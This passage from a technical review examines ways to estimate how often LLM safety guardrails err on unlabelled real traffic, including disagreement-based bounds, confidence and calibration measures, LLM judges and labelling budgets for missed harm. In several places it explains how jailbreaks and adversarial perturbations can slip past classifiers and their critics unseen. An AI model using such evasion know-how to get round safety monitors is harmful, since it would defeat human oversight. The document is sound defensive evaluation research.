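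The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained specifically to make this classifier's error look high, whereas nobody chose the true labels or the target data with that aim. For a content policy, this argument is reasonable for the labels but weaker for the data, because people who write jailbreaks search for messages that a guardrail lets through.

DIS² is closely related to the Ben-David bound, which uses the worst pair of classifiers in a class, but in DIS² one member of the pair is always the deployed classifier. Stavropoulos gives a standard bound of this kind, which still adds the best joint error λ. DIS² has no λ because it assumes that both domains share one labelling rule and that the critic is bad enough. Mishra and Liu (2025) proved in *ODD* that λ returns if the labelling rules differ, so the bound for the novelists' application, which has its own policy on threats,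 would again include an unmeasured term.

### The theorem and its sampling term

With probability at least 1 − δ, if the assumption holds for the trained critic,

target error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, c) + √((n_S + 4n_T) × log(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out benchmark and traffic messages. For 10,000 of each and 99% confidence, the last term is √(50,000 × 4.605 / 200,000,000), or about 0.034. That is more than three times the prevalence in the running example.

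The factor of 4 arises because a benchmark message counts towards both the source error and the source disagreement. It can move the total up or down by 1/n_S, a range of 2/n_S, while a traffic message can only raise it, by up to 1/n_T. Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the term, squares these ranges, so the 2 becomes a 4. Adding traffic therefore barely shrinks the term while the benchmark stays small.

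| Held-out benchmark messages | Held-out traffic messages | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.003 |

Reducing the term to 0.001, a tenth of the prevalence, would take about 11.5 million messages from each domain. A developer can generate more synthetic prompts cheaply, but each needs a correct label.

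Still, this is far better than the Ben-David bound's sampling term, which was about 11 for a linear probe on 4,096 features. DIS² avoids such a large term by testing a single trained critic on held-out data. But the developer has to trust that training found a critic with a large enough discrepancy, because otherwise the bound is too low.

For a safety classifier the calculation would go like this:

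1. Freeze the classifier, record its decision on every message, and split both datasets into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train a linear critic on the training parts. The label for a benchmark message is the classifier's decision, and the label for a traffic message is the opposite of the classifier's decision.
3. Repeat from many random starting points and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. Mishra and Liu trained 30 critics for each dataset.
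4. Measure the source error and the discrepancy on the held-out parts, and add the sampling term.

With two classes, the second step is ordinary logistic regression, so the procedure takes little compute once the features have been computed. Only the last step uses the benchmark's true labels.

### The bound for the running example

A linear critic can always copy the classifier, which gives a discrepancy of zero. The best critic's discrepancy is therefore at least zero, so the bound is at least the source error plus the sampling term. In the running example, that minimum is 3.5% + 3.4% = 6.9%, while the true error is 2.03%.

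The change in prevalence makes this bound much looser, as it did the Ben-David bound. A critic that flags everything disagrees with the classifier on 51.5% of the benchmark and 97.1% of the traffic, so the bound is at least 0.035 + 0.456 + 0.034 = 0.525. The assumption holds by a wide margin and the bound is valid, but a developer learns only that the classifier is wrong on no more than about half of the traffic.

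A developer with a good estimate of prevalence can reduce this problem by keeping the 5,000 safe prompts and about 50 of the unsafe ones. The benchmark then has the same 1% prevalence as the traffic, and a source error of about 2%. But with only 5,050 benchmark prompts, the sampling term grows to 0.045, so the floor falls only from 6.9% to about 6.6%.

### Tests on images

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, covering everyday objects, satellite photographs and tumour slides. One test went from computer-rendered objects to photographs, the closest of these to the shift from a synthetic benchmark to real traffic. The networks were trained either in the ordinary way or with one of four domain adaptation methods, two of them adversarial.

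The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, and the coverage, which is the fraction of tested shifts where the true error did not exceed the stated bound. "Ordinary" means any network trained without an adversary. Thresholded confidence estimates the error from the share of target examples on which the network's confidence is low.

| Method | Gap, ordinary | Coverage, ordinary | Gap, adversarial | Coverage, adversarial |
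|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 0.12 | 0.108 | 0.02 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.18 |
| DIS² on full features | 0.281 | 1.00 | 0.192 | 1.00 |
| DIS² on logits | 0.150 | 0.989 | 0.094 | 0.75 |
| DIS² on logits, without the sampling term | 0.083 | 0.76 | 0.064 | 0.42 |

On ordinary networks, thresholded confidence was closer to the truth on average, but it understated the error on 70% of the shifts, by an average of 8.4 points. The logit version of DIS² understated the error on about 1% of the shifts, by 0.1 points. The confidence method is also hard to turn into an equally good bound by adding a margin. Rosenfeld and Garg learned a margin from all but one of the datasets, aiming for 95% coverage, and applied it to the remaining one. The average gap rose to 0.150, the same as for DIS², and coverage reached 94.4%, but when the bound failed, it still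 understated the error by 8.8 points on average.

Part of the 15-point gap for DIS² comes from the term for sampling error, which is at least 18 points for the smallest test sets, with 68 images. Dropping the term nearly halved the gap, but then about a quarter of the bounds failed. These results are reasonable for networks whose accuracy fell by as much as 70 points, but a bound that is 15 points too high is useless for a classifier with a true error of 2%.

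With target labels, one can sometimes prove afterwards that the assumption held. Among shifts with at least 500 test images, Rosenfeld and Garg proved it for 55.7% when the critic used the full features and 25.7% when it used the logits. The other cases remain undecided. They also found a rough warning sign that needs no target labels. When they restricted the critic to too few features, it took longer to learn to agree with the classifier on the source data, and the bound was more likely to fail.

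The success of the logit version may not carry over to guardrails. Only one of the 11 datasets, the tumour slides, had two classes. Many safety classifiers reduce a message to a single harm score, and a linear critic given only this score can do little more than move the threshold or reverse the decision. If a new jailbreak scores as low as ordinary harmless requests, no such critic can flag the jailbreak without also flagging those requests. Using the full features would be safer but would loosen the bound.

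### How invariant features suppress the disagreement

Any pair of classifiers can be used as a domain discriminator, and the critic and the classifier together have an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2 at this task. Domain-adversarial training makes discriminators less accurate, so it also lowers the discrepancy of any critic that uses the aligned features. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore predicted that the assumption would be less likely to hold for networks trained this way.

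The one-dimensional example from Zhao and colleagues shows that the bound can fail completely. In the original data, a classifier that flags everything above −1/2 is perfect on the benchmark but flags all of the traffic, half of it wrongly. The best linear critic flags nothing, so it disagrees with the classifier on half of the benchmark and all of the traffic, a discrepancy of 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is 50%, which equals the true error. Zhao and colleagues' encoder then makes the two sets of features identical, so every critic disagrees with a given classifier equally often on both, and the largest discrepancy is zero. A classifier that is perfect on the benchmark then gets a bound of 0%, although its true error on traffic is 100%.

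In the running example, a difference in prevalence is enough to make the bound false. Suppose that after alignment the best possible discriminator is right only 55% of the time, and the aligned classifier has a source error of 3.5%. Then no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.10, so the bound is at most 0.035 + 0.10 + 0.034 = 0.169, or 16.9%. But by the earlier argument from flag rates, this classifier must be wrong on at least 35.5% of the traffic.

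The image tests agree with the prediction. For adversarially trained networks, coverage of the logit version fell from 0.989 to 0.75, and the failed bounds understated the error by 5.3 points on average. The average gap improved from 0.150 to 0.094, so alignment would seem to have helped if judged by that measure alone. The full-feature version kept a coverage of 1.00, with an average gap of 0.192. This is probably because adversarial training leaves information about the domain in the full features that a newly trained critic can still find, much as Elazar and Goldberg's newly trained classifier recovered information that their adversary had missed.

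This is a serious problem for a bound built on invariant features. A small discrepancy is evidence of a small error only if nobody has trained the features to make it small. A developer evaluating a classifier already in service can train the critic on the classifier's features without changing them. For an aligned classifier, the developer could give the critic features from a separate encoder trained without alignment. The proof allows this because it doesn't require the critic and the classifier to share features, but the bound would probably be looser. In their tests, Rosenfeld and Garg instead gave the critic the aligned network's own features or logits.

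### Overlapping domains and a test on toxic comments

Mishra and Liu noticed that where the domains overlap, the critic is trained to agree with the classifier on benchmark messages and disagree with it on traffic messages of the same kind. This can make the critic disagree more than it needs to, which loosens the bound. Their method, ODD, first trains a domain discriminator, then multiplies the reward for disagreeing on a traffic message by the discriminator's probability that the message is traffic. It assumes that, within the overlap, the classifier makes no more mistakes on the traffic than on the benchmark.

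In Mishra and Liu's rerun of the image tests, this reduced the average gap of the logit version from 0.153 to 0.119 on ordinary networks, but coverage fell from 0.989 to 0.934. On adversarially trained networks, the gap fell from 0.088 to 0.074 and coverage from 0.75 to 0.73. They point out that alignment can make the domains seem to overlap more than they do, which makes ODD too lenient when the true error is high. ODD may make little difference with a synthetic benchmark and an ordinary classifier. If a discriminator is 98% accurate, nearly all of the traffic gets a weight close to 1, making ODD almost the same as DIS².

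Mishra and Liu also ran what they describe as the first test of DIS² on language, using CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The source domain was comments without the dataset's "black" identity label, and the target was comments with it. They balanced the toxic and non-toxic classes and trained a linear classifier on embeddings from BERT, an older language model. Its error was about 25% on the source and 35% on the target. DIS² gave a bound of about 42%, and ODD about 37%.

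Both bounds were valid, but the test covered only one shift, between two sets of human-written comments with equal prevalence, and used a weak classifier. ODD's bound may also have been valid only because of the sampling term. With about 9,000 held-out comments from each domain, that term would be 3.6 points, and without it ODD's figure would have been about 33%, below the true error. There seems to be no published test of either method on a language-model guardrail or on a shift from synthetic to real prompts.

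### Training losses that understate disagreement

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the loss used in DIS² can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and an unlimited choice of critics.

The best critic disagrees with the classifier on any kind of example that is more common in the target than in the source. With K classes, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss disagrees only if that kind of example is less than K/(2K − 2) times as common in the source as in the target. For ten classes this threshold is 0.56. If a kind of image is 70% as common in the source as in the target, the best critic disagrees on it, but the critic that minimises the loss agrees. This makes the measured discrepancy too small, and therefore the bound too.

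The replacement loss for a target example is

−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's label. It rewards the critic for moving away from that label and leaves open which other label the critic prefers. Marchant and colleagues proved that, paired with the usual loss on the source, it leads to the largest discrepancy in the limit of unlimited data.

For two classes, the threshold K/(2K − 2) is 1 and the old and new losses are equivalent. The correction therefore changes nothing for a classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", but it matters for a guardrail that assigns each message to one of several categories of harm.

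Marchant and colleagues repeated the image tests on 130 combinations of shift and model. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. Among adversarially trained networks, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6, so poor training of the critic explains some of those failures, and alignment remains a plausible cause of the rest. Rosenfeld and Garg had found that on ordinary networks the DIS² bounds failed no more often than δ allows, but in the replication they failed too often under both losses when δ was small.

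In the experiment most relevant to a guardrail, Marchant and colleagues attacked up to half of the target images. The attack changed images by amounts too small to matter to a person, so that the network made more mistakes while the critic continued to agree with it. The new loss found a larger discrepancy than either of two earlier losses in 87.5% of cases with no attack and in all cases with half the images attacked.

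Even so, the bounds understated the error by more as the attack grew. On one version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the true error rose from 9.3% to 35.7% when the attacker altered half the images, while the bound went from 28.7% to 28.5%. That is a single run, and Marchant and colleagues caution against reading much into individual pairs, but the overall pattern is the same. The new loss also gave uninformative bounds of 100% for every shift on CIFAR-100 and on a set of office objects, with or without an attack.

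This attacker could compute gradients through both the network and the critic, which ordinary chatbot users cannot do. But a jailbreak can have a similar effect without such access if its features resemble those of harmless benchmark prompts. The critic must agree with the classifier on those prompts, so it has little room to disagree on the jailbreak.

The same critic can also be used to raise an alarm without estimating an error rate. Detectron, an existing test for harmful shifts, raises an alarm when a critic can disagree with the classifier more often on new data than on fresh source data. On heart disease records with five levels of severity, the new loss raised the test's AUROC from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten target samples, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. An alarm that compared a synthetic benchmark with real traffic would probably go off on the first day, because the two are easy to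 tell apart. Comparing one month's traffic with the next might be more useful, but an alarm would still not show how large the error is.

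## Can confidence scores or a second model predict guardrail errors?

Check models and critics both have to train on the traffic. Other estimates take less compute and don't align any features. They use the probability that a guardrail already gives with each decision, or compare its decisions with another model's. These estimates can work reasonably well if the guardrail is unsure about the messages it gets wrong. If the guardrail is confident about those messages, estimates based on its probabilities fail, and a second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

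### Three estimates from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chose. If it gives a message a 3% chance of being unsafe, it labels the message safe with 97% confidence. In the 2022 paper that contains their identifiability result, Garg and colleagues also compare several ways of estimating error from confidence.

Suppose the classifier in the running example is right 96.5% of the time on the benchmark, with an average confidence of 98.5%. On traffic, its average confidence is 99.2% because most messages are plainly harmless. On the benchmark, 3.5% of its decisions have a confidence below 80%, the same as its error rate. On traffic, 2.1% of decisions fall below that threshold.

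| Method | Calculation | Estimated error | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 100% − 99.2% | 0.8% | Average confidence equals accuracy in traffic |
| Difference of confidences | 3.5% + 98.5% − 99.2% | 2.8% | The classifier is overconfident by the same amount in both domains |
| Average thresholded confidence | Share of traffic decisions below 80% | 2.1% | Confident mistakes are as common in traffic as unconfident correct decisions |

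The true error is 2.03%, so the third method comes closest with these invented numbers. That method sets the threshold so that the share of benchmark decisions below it equals the benchmark error. Some decisions below the threshold are correct and some above it are wrong, but the estimate matches the benchmark error because these two groups are the same size. The estimate is right for traffic only if the two groups are also the same size there.

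Suppose users find a rewording that gets 45 more harmful messages per 10,000 past the classifier, which used to flag these messages with 99% confidence and now passes them with the same confidence. The miss rate rises from 5% to 50% and the true error rises to 2.48%, but all three estimates stay the same because none of the confidences has changed.

A different measure of confidence would not help. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proves that with two classes, the common measures, including entropy, rank decisions in the same order. The thresholded estimate depends only on that order, so it is the same whichever of these measures is used.

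Garg and colleagues tested the methods on two text datasets, using a small language model fine-tuned on each. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after they rescaled the confidences to fit the source data. The last row uses the share of examples on which two separately trained copies of the model disagree.

| Method | Toxic comments | Product reviews |
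|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Disagreement between two copies | 16.7 | 17.9 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate on both, but on toxic comments, the task closer to safety classification, its average gap was more than three times the running example's entire error. It also did worse when the target images showed new varieties of the objects in the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. The best version was then off by 7 to 18 points on average, compared with 4 to 10 for familiar varieties. A new kind of jailbreak is a similar change. The method does not give an upper bound on the error either, and it understated the error on most shifts in Rosenfeld and Garg's image tests.

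### Are guardrails well calibrated?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that decisions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier is from this. Decisions are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

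*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) measured calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, for nine guardrails on public benchmarks. The average error ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for responses. Several guardrails made most of their decisions, including many wrong ones, with over 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a guardrail can classify well and still give misleading probabilities.

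Calibration error also depends heavily on the data. The first Llama Guard had a calibration error of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The difference of confidences method assumes that overconfidence stays constant between domains, which looks implausible for a guardrail like this.

Newer guardrails are somewhat better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on seven benchmarks not used to train the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average calibration error, 8.75%. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best at ranking unsafe messages above safe ones, but its calibration error was 13.8%. The smaller Granite Guardian had an error of 3% on one set of responses and 65% on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as questions about killing mosquitoes.

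The two papers sometimes report different calibration figures for the same model and dataset. For WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation data, Liu and colleagues report 33.8% and Lek and colleagues report 20.6%. The teams may have prompted the model or calculated confidence differently, so a published figure may not apply to a developer's own setup.

Confidence scores that are perfectly calibrated on a benchmark would not stay calibrated on traffic with a different share of unsafe messages. LLaDA-Guard hides words in a message and compares how well a language model restores them when given the label "unsafe" and when given the label "safe". It converts the result into a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. If the scores are calibrated for that balance, but only 1% of traffic is unsafe and nothing else differs, messages scored as 90% likely to be unsafe are unsafe about 8%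 of the time.

This can also make an error estimate too high. The classifier in the running example might report only two levels of confidence, one for flagged messages and one for unflagged ones, both perfectly calibrated on the half-unsafe benchmark. Its average confidence on traffic would then imply an error of 4.8%, the same overestimate as from matching the flag rate alone.

Liu and colleagues found that simple corrections helped. Rescaling the confidences with labelled validation data worked best for responses. For prompts, adjusting for the guardrail's built-in bias toward one label worked well without labelled data. Neither correction can detect when the guardrail is confidently wrong about a new attack.

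### Agreement between models

The rate at which two models disagree equals the classifier's error rate only if the classifier shares exactly half of the other model's mistakes (see the formula for check models). Two copies trained on the same data often share more than half, which makes the estimate too low.

With three classifiers, one can solve for their error rates if their mistakes are independent. Write a₁₂ for the share of messages on which the first two agree, and let c₁₂ = 2a₁₂ − 1. Independence gives c₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. Combining the three pairs gives

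(1 − 2e₁)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Every term on the right-hand side of the equation can be estimated from unlabelled traffic. But the equation has two solutions, e₁ and 1 − e₁, because reversing every true label would not change how often the classifiers agree. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) chooses between them by assuming that most of the classifiers are better than chance, which is reasonable for commercial guardrails.

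Independence is much harder to justify. Suppose three guardrails each make independent mistakes on 2% of ordinary messages, and all three also pass the same new jailbreak, which makes up 0.45% of traffic. Each has a true error of 2.4%, but the formula gives 2.0%. The formula leaves out the jailbreak because the guardrails agree on it.

Platanios and colleagues add logical rules to the comparison. For example, a phrase cannot name both a city and an animal, so a system that assigns it to both must have made a mistake. With such rules, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on four datasets. Similar rules apply to moderation, where a message that counts as extremely graphic violence must also count as violence. But the rules can't detect the error when every classifier labels a harmful message safe in every category, because those labels are consistent with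 each other.

Asking the same model several times doesn't predict its errors any better. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) studied a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before it decides. Generating the reasoning again changed only 2.5% of its decisions on text, but its F1 on text was only about 79, so it was wrong far more often than it changed its decision.

Models from different companies can share confident mistakes too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. The sample is small and exploratory, but the result fits the earlier evidence that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The problem is worse with only two labels than in a multiple-choice test, because two models that are both wrong about a message must give it the same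 label.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also have a large language model judge each message or each guardrail decision and treat its answers as labels, but the judge has to be more accurate than the guardrail. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. Almost any judge would be weaker than a classifier with a 2% error rate, so it would probably understate the classifier's accuracy.

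If the true error is 2.03%, a judge that marks 95% of correct decisions as correct and 95% of wrong decisions as wrong would mark 6.83% of decisions as wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects this overestimate with the same algebra as the label-shift estimate of prevalence: (6.83% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 2.03%.

The correction is very sensitive to the share of correct decisions that the judge recognises. If the developer assumes 95% but the true share in traffic is 93%, the estimated error doubles to 4.2%. If the true share is 97%, the estimate falls below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore recommends the correction only when the judge has been measured on enough labelled data that are representative of the target. A developer without labelled traffic cannot be confident that the data are representative.

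False alarms are the main difficulty when harm is rare. In the running example, using a judge that catches 90% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would give an estimated prevalence of 1.9%, nearly twice the true figure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that the false-positive rate is the main source of bias for rare violations, and proposes measuring it on a sample from the same traffic.

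Many judges raise far more false alarms than that. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checked its judge against human labels on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. If it had the same error rates on the running example's traffic, and its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, it would disagree with the classifier on about 15% of messages. Its false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the false alarms in the check came from responses that mentioned a dangerous topic without providing anything harmful. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, also found far more false alarms than misses in one of its checks, with 112 false alarms and 2 misses.

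Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, three of the judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. For one of them, misses outnumbered false alarms by about 20 to 1 under one set of instructions and 5 to 1 under another. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring customer-transaction agents in production caught only about a fifth of the defects. On one set it reported no defects, and no correction can recover the true rate from zero. A developer therefore can't treat a judge's figure as an upper or lower bound without checking that judge.

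The performance of LLM judges also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

The most discouraging results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four safety judges with human labels on responses that language models gave under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to 50%. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, since one judge's AUROC on one model's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

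This was an unusually hard test, because annotators labelled only responses that another automated judge had scored as harmful. That excluded easy refusals, on which the judges being tested would probably have done well, and any harm that the first judge had missed. The result suggests that judges are least reliable on the unusual messages that a guardrail is also likely to get wrong, but it doesn't mean that they are no better than chance on ordinary traffic.

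### CorrectGuard

Faulkner and colleagues come closest to testing whether a second model can predict a guardrail's errors on unfamiliar data. They train this second model, which they call a correctness model, only on labelled datasets.

The researchers used up to 6,000 examples from each of 13 public datasets, which cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract information, and harmless questions. They held out one dataset at a time, trained or prompted the correctness model with examples from the other 12, and tested it on the held-out dataset. Averages give each dataset equal weight.

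They tried four kinds of correctness model:

- **Prompted**: GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten labelled examples.
- **Fine-tuned**: an open language model with 7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to predict correctness.
- **Embedding**: a small neural network that uses a numerical representation of the message.
- **Fingerprint**: the same kind of network with a privacy-preserving version of that representation. The researchers removed personal information from the message, kept only the sign of each number in its representation, and added noise.

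The table shows how often each kind of predictor correctly judged whether a guardrail decision was right. For the prompted and fine-tuned models, it uses the best version of each. A predictor that assumed every decision was right would be correct as often as the guardrail itself.

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Embedding | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 73.4% | 72.6% | 59.1% |
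| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 76.1% | 70.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 76.2% | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Prompted models did best for all three guardrails, with a gain of about 25 percentage points for the weakest and smaller gains for the other two. There were many errors to find, because the guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of unsafe messages in these datasets. With two labels, calling a decision wrong is the same as giving the message the opposite label, so GPT-5.4 was acting as a judge that is also given the guardrail's answer. Its gains show that it classified the messages better than these guardrails did. For a guardrail that is 98% accurate, a correctness model that is right 84% of the time would be much worse than assuming that every decision is right.

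Results varied sharply between datasets. Two of the three prompting methods improved on Granite Guardian for 11 of the 13 datasets, but on Qwen3Guard for only six. One of the two exceptions for Granite Guardian was OpenOrca, the only dataset made up entirely of harmless messages and, in that respect, the closest of the 13 to ordinary traffic.

#### Useful for ranking

The correctness models were better at ranking decisions than at estimating how reliable the decisions were. When Faulkner and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions by the score from Phi-4, the best of the fine-tuned models, the top fifth were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. The embedding network ranked decisions nearly as well on average and used much less compute.

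A developer could use such a ranking to accept the decisions with the highest scores and send the rest to a stronger automated system. With the best correctness model for each guardrail, the developer could accept 24% to 36% of decisions while keeping the error among them at or below 10%. With a 15% limit, the share rose to between 37.5% and 52%. Fingerprints were much less useful, since at the 10% limit they allowed a developer to accept 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and under 2% of the other guardrails'.

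#### Why a 20-point calibration error is too large

The lowest average calibration error was 0.206, for Phi-4 with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, and the highest was 0.354. There is no figure for the prompted models because the version of GPT-5.4 used did not provide probabilities.

A developer could estimate the error by averaging the predicted probabilities of correctness over the traffic and subtracting the result from 100%. The estimate can be wrong by as much as the calibration error. If the average probability is 98% and the calibration error is 20.6 points, the true error could be anywhere from 0 to 22.6%. The estimate may be closer than that, because overconfidence on some messages can cancel underconfidence on others, but a developer would need labels to know whether it had. Guaranteeing that an estimate of 2% is within half a point of the true error would require a calibration error of 0.5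 points, about a fortieth of the best result.

A baseline that assumes every decision is right has a calibration error equal to the guardrail's error rate. This was 0.307 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, so Phi-4 improved on the baseline. For a guardrail with a 2% error rate, the baseline's calibration error would be 0.02, a tenth of Phi-4's.

Faulkner and colleagues likewise recommend their own tool for ranking decisions and choosing which to accept, but "not necessarily as an accurate estimator of aggregate guardrail accuracy". They advise basing any cut-off on observed error rates.

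All 13 held-out datasets are public benchmarks, and most contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Holding out a dataset excludes it from the correctness model's training examples, but GPT-5.4 may have been trained on some of these datasets. It would not have been trained on a customer's private traffic, so the prompted models could do worse on that traffic than these results suggest.

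## What can be said about rare missed harm, and what would a few labels add?

Overall error is a poor safety measure when harm is rare. In the running example's traffic, a classifier that never flags anything has a lower error (1%) than one that catches 95 of every 100 unsafe messages (2.03%).

In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) evaluate nine models that predicted which emergency patients would soon return to hospital. All nine were 97.7% accurate, roughly what a model would score by predicting that nobody returns, and their AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60. Agreement between annotators and auditors can likewise be arbitrarily high when almost everything is harmless, so Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used a different check on their annotators. For each category, they audited ten messages that annotators had labelled undesired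 and ten that the model had scored above 50%, and computed F1 on those.

### What the flag rate shows by itself

Unlabelled traffic is enough to measure the flag rate, q, under any kind of shift. In the running example q is 2.93%, so false alarms make up at most 2.93% of the traffic and misses at most 97.07%, because only flagged messages can be false alarms and only unflagged messages can be misses. Neither limit can be tightened without further assumptions, since every flagged message might be safe and every unflagged message unsafe.

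Knowing the prevalence, π, helps. Flagged messages are either caught harm, which makes up π minus the missed share, or false alarms. Therefore

false alarms = q − π + missed share

error = q − π + 2 × missed share

If 1% of the traffic is unsafe, missed unsafe messages make up between 0 and 1% of all messages, false alarms make up between 1.93% and 2.93%, and the total error is between 1.93% and 3.93%. These ranges are fairly narrow, but the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier misses, could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

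The prevalence has to come from outside the unlabelled data. According to *Consistent security model deployment with FPR calibration*, a blog post by the vendor Cisco, attacks usually make up less than 0.1% of traffic. If that were true of a given product, missed attacks would also make up less than 0.1% of its traffic, but this would hold even if its classifier never flagged anything.

If reviewers are allowed to read flagged messages, they also learn that caught harm makes up 0.95% of the traffic. The missed share is then π − 0.95%, where π is the prevalence of harm, but calculating it this way requires a very precise π. Labelling 10,000 random messages would estimate π only to within about 0.2 percentage points, so the missed share could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.25%. It is better to label unflagged messages rather than random ones.

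### The flag rates that developers report

Cunningham and colleagues reported that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* instead describes this figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The difference hardly matters for false alarms, since nearly all queries are harmless.

Anthropic also reports on its page that the refusal rate fell 87% from the first generation of classifiers, but this is less certain. The earlier figure of 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations in *Constitutional Classifiers*. That is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant. The figure also counts conversations, not queries. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production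 queries, and by that comparison the drop was only about a third.

Reports from 2026 are similar. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 trigger, a less capable model answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch statement that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, so fewer than 5% contained a false alarm that caused one. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Real attempts at biological misuse are presumably far rarer than these fallbacks were, so most of the fallbacks removed must have been false alarms. The reduction alone doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic said the classifiers on the later Fable 5.1 would still block some benign or borderline uses, but with fewer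 false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

Cunningham and colleagues' evidence on misses comes from red-teamers, who tried to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break. But red-teamers' attempts are not a random sample of traffic, so we can't convert their success rate into a missed share.

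### How many labels it takes to limit the misses

Suppose annotators label n random unflagged messages and find nothing unsafe. If a share u of all unflagged messages is unsafe, the chance of this result is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of u at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The last column of the table applies if reviewers have also read the flagged messages and so know that the classifier catches 95 unsafe messages per 10,000.

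| Unflagged messages labelled, none unsafe | Upper limit on unsafe share | Highest miss rate within that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

In the running example, though, about 0.05% of unflagged messages are unsafe, so a random sample of 6,000 would contain about three, and the chance of finding none is under 5%. If annotators found three, the upper limit on the missed share would be about 7.8/n, or 0.13%. Cisco's post gives a rule of thumb for false-positive rates that also works here. Estimating a small rate p to within half its value takes about 16/p messages, which is 32,000 random messages for a missed share of 0.05%.

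Detecting a large failure takes far fewer labels. A sample of 2,000 unflagged messages would contain about ten unsafe ones if the miss rate had risen to 50%, compared with about one if the rate had stayed at 5%. The label-shift formula understated the missed share nineteenfold in the 50% case, and labelling 2,000 messages would have been enough to detect that failure.

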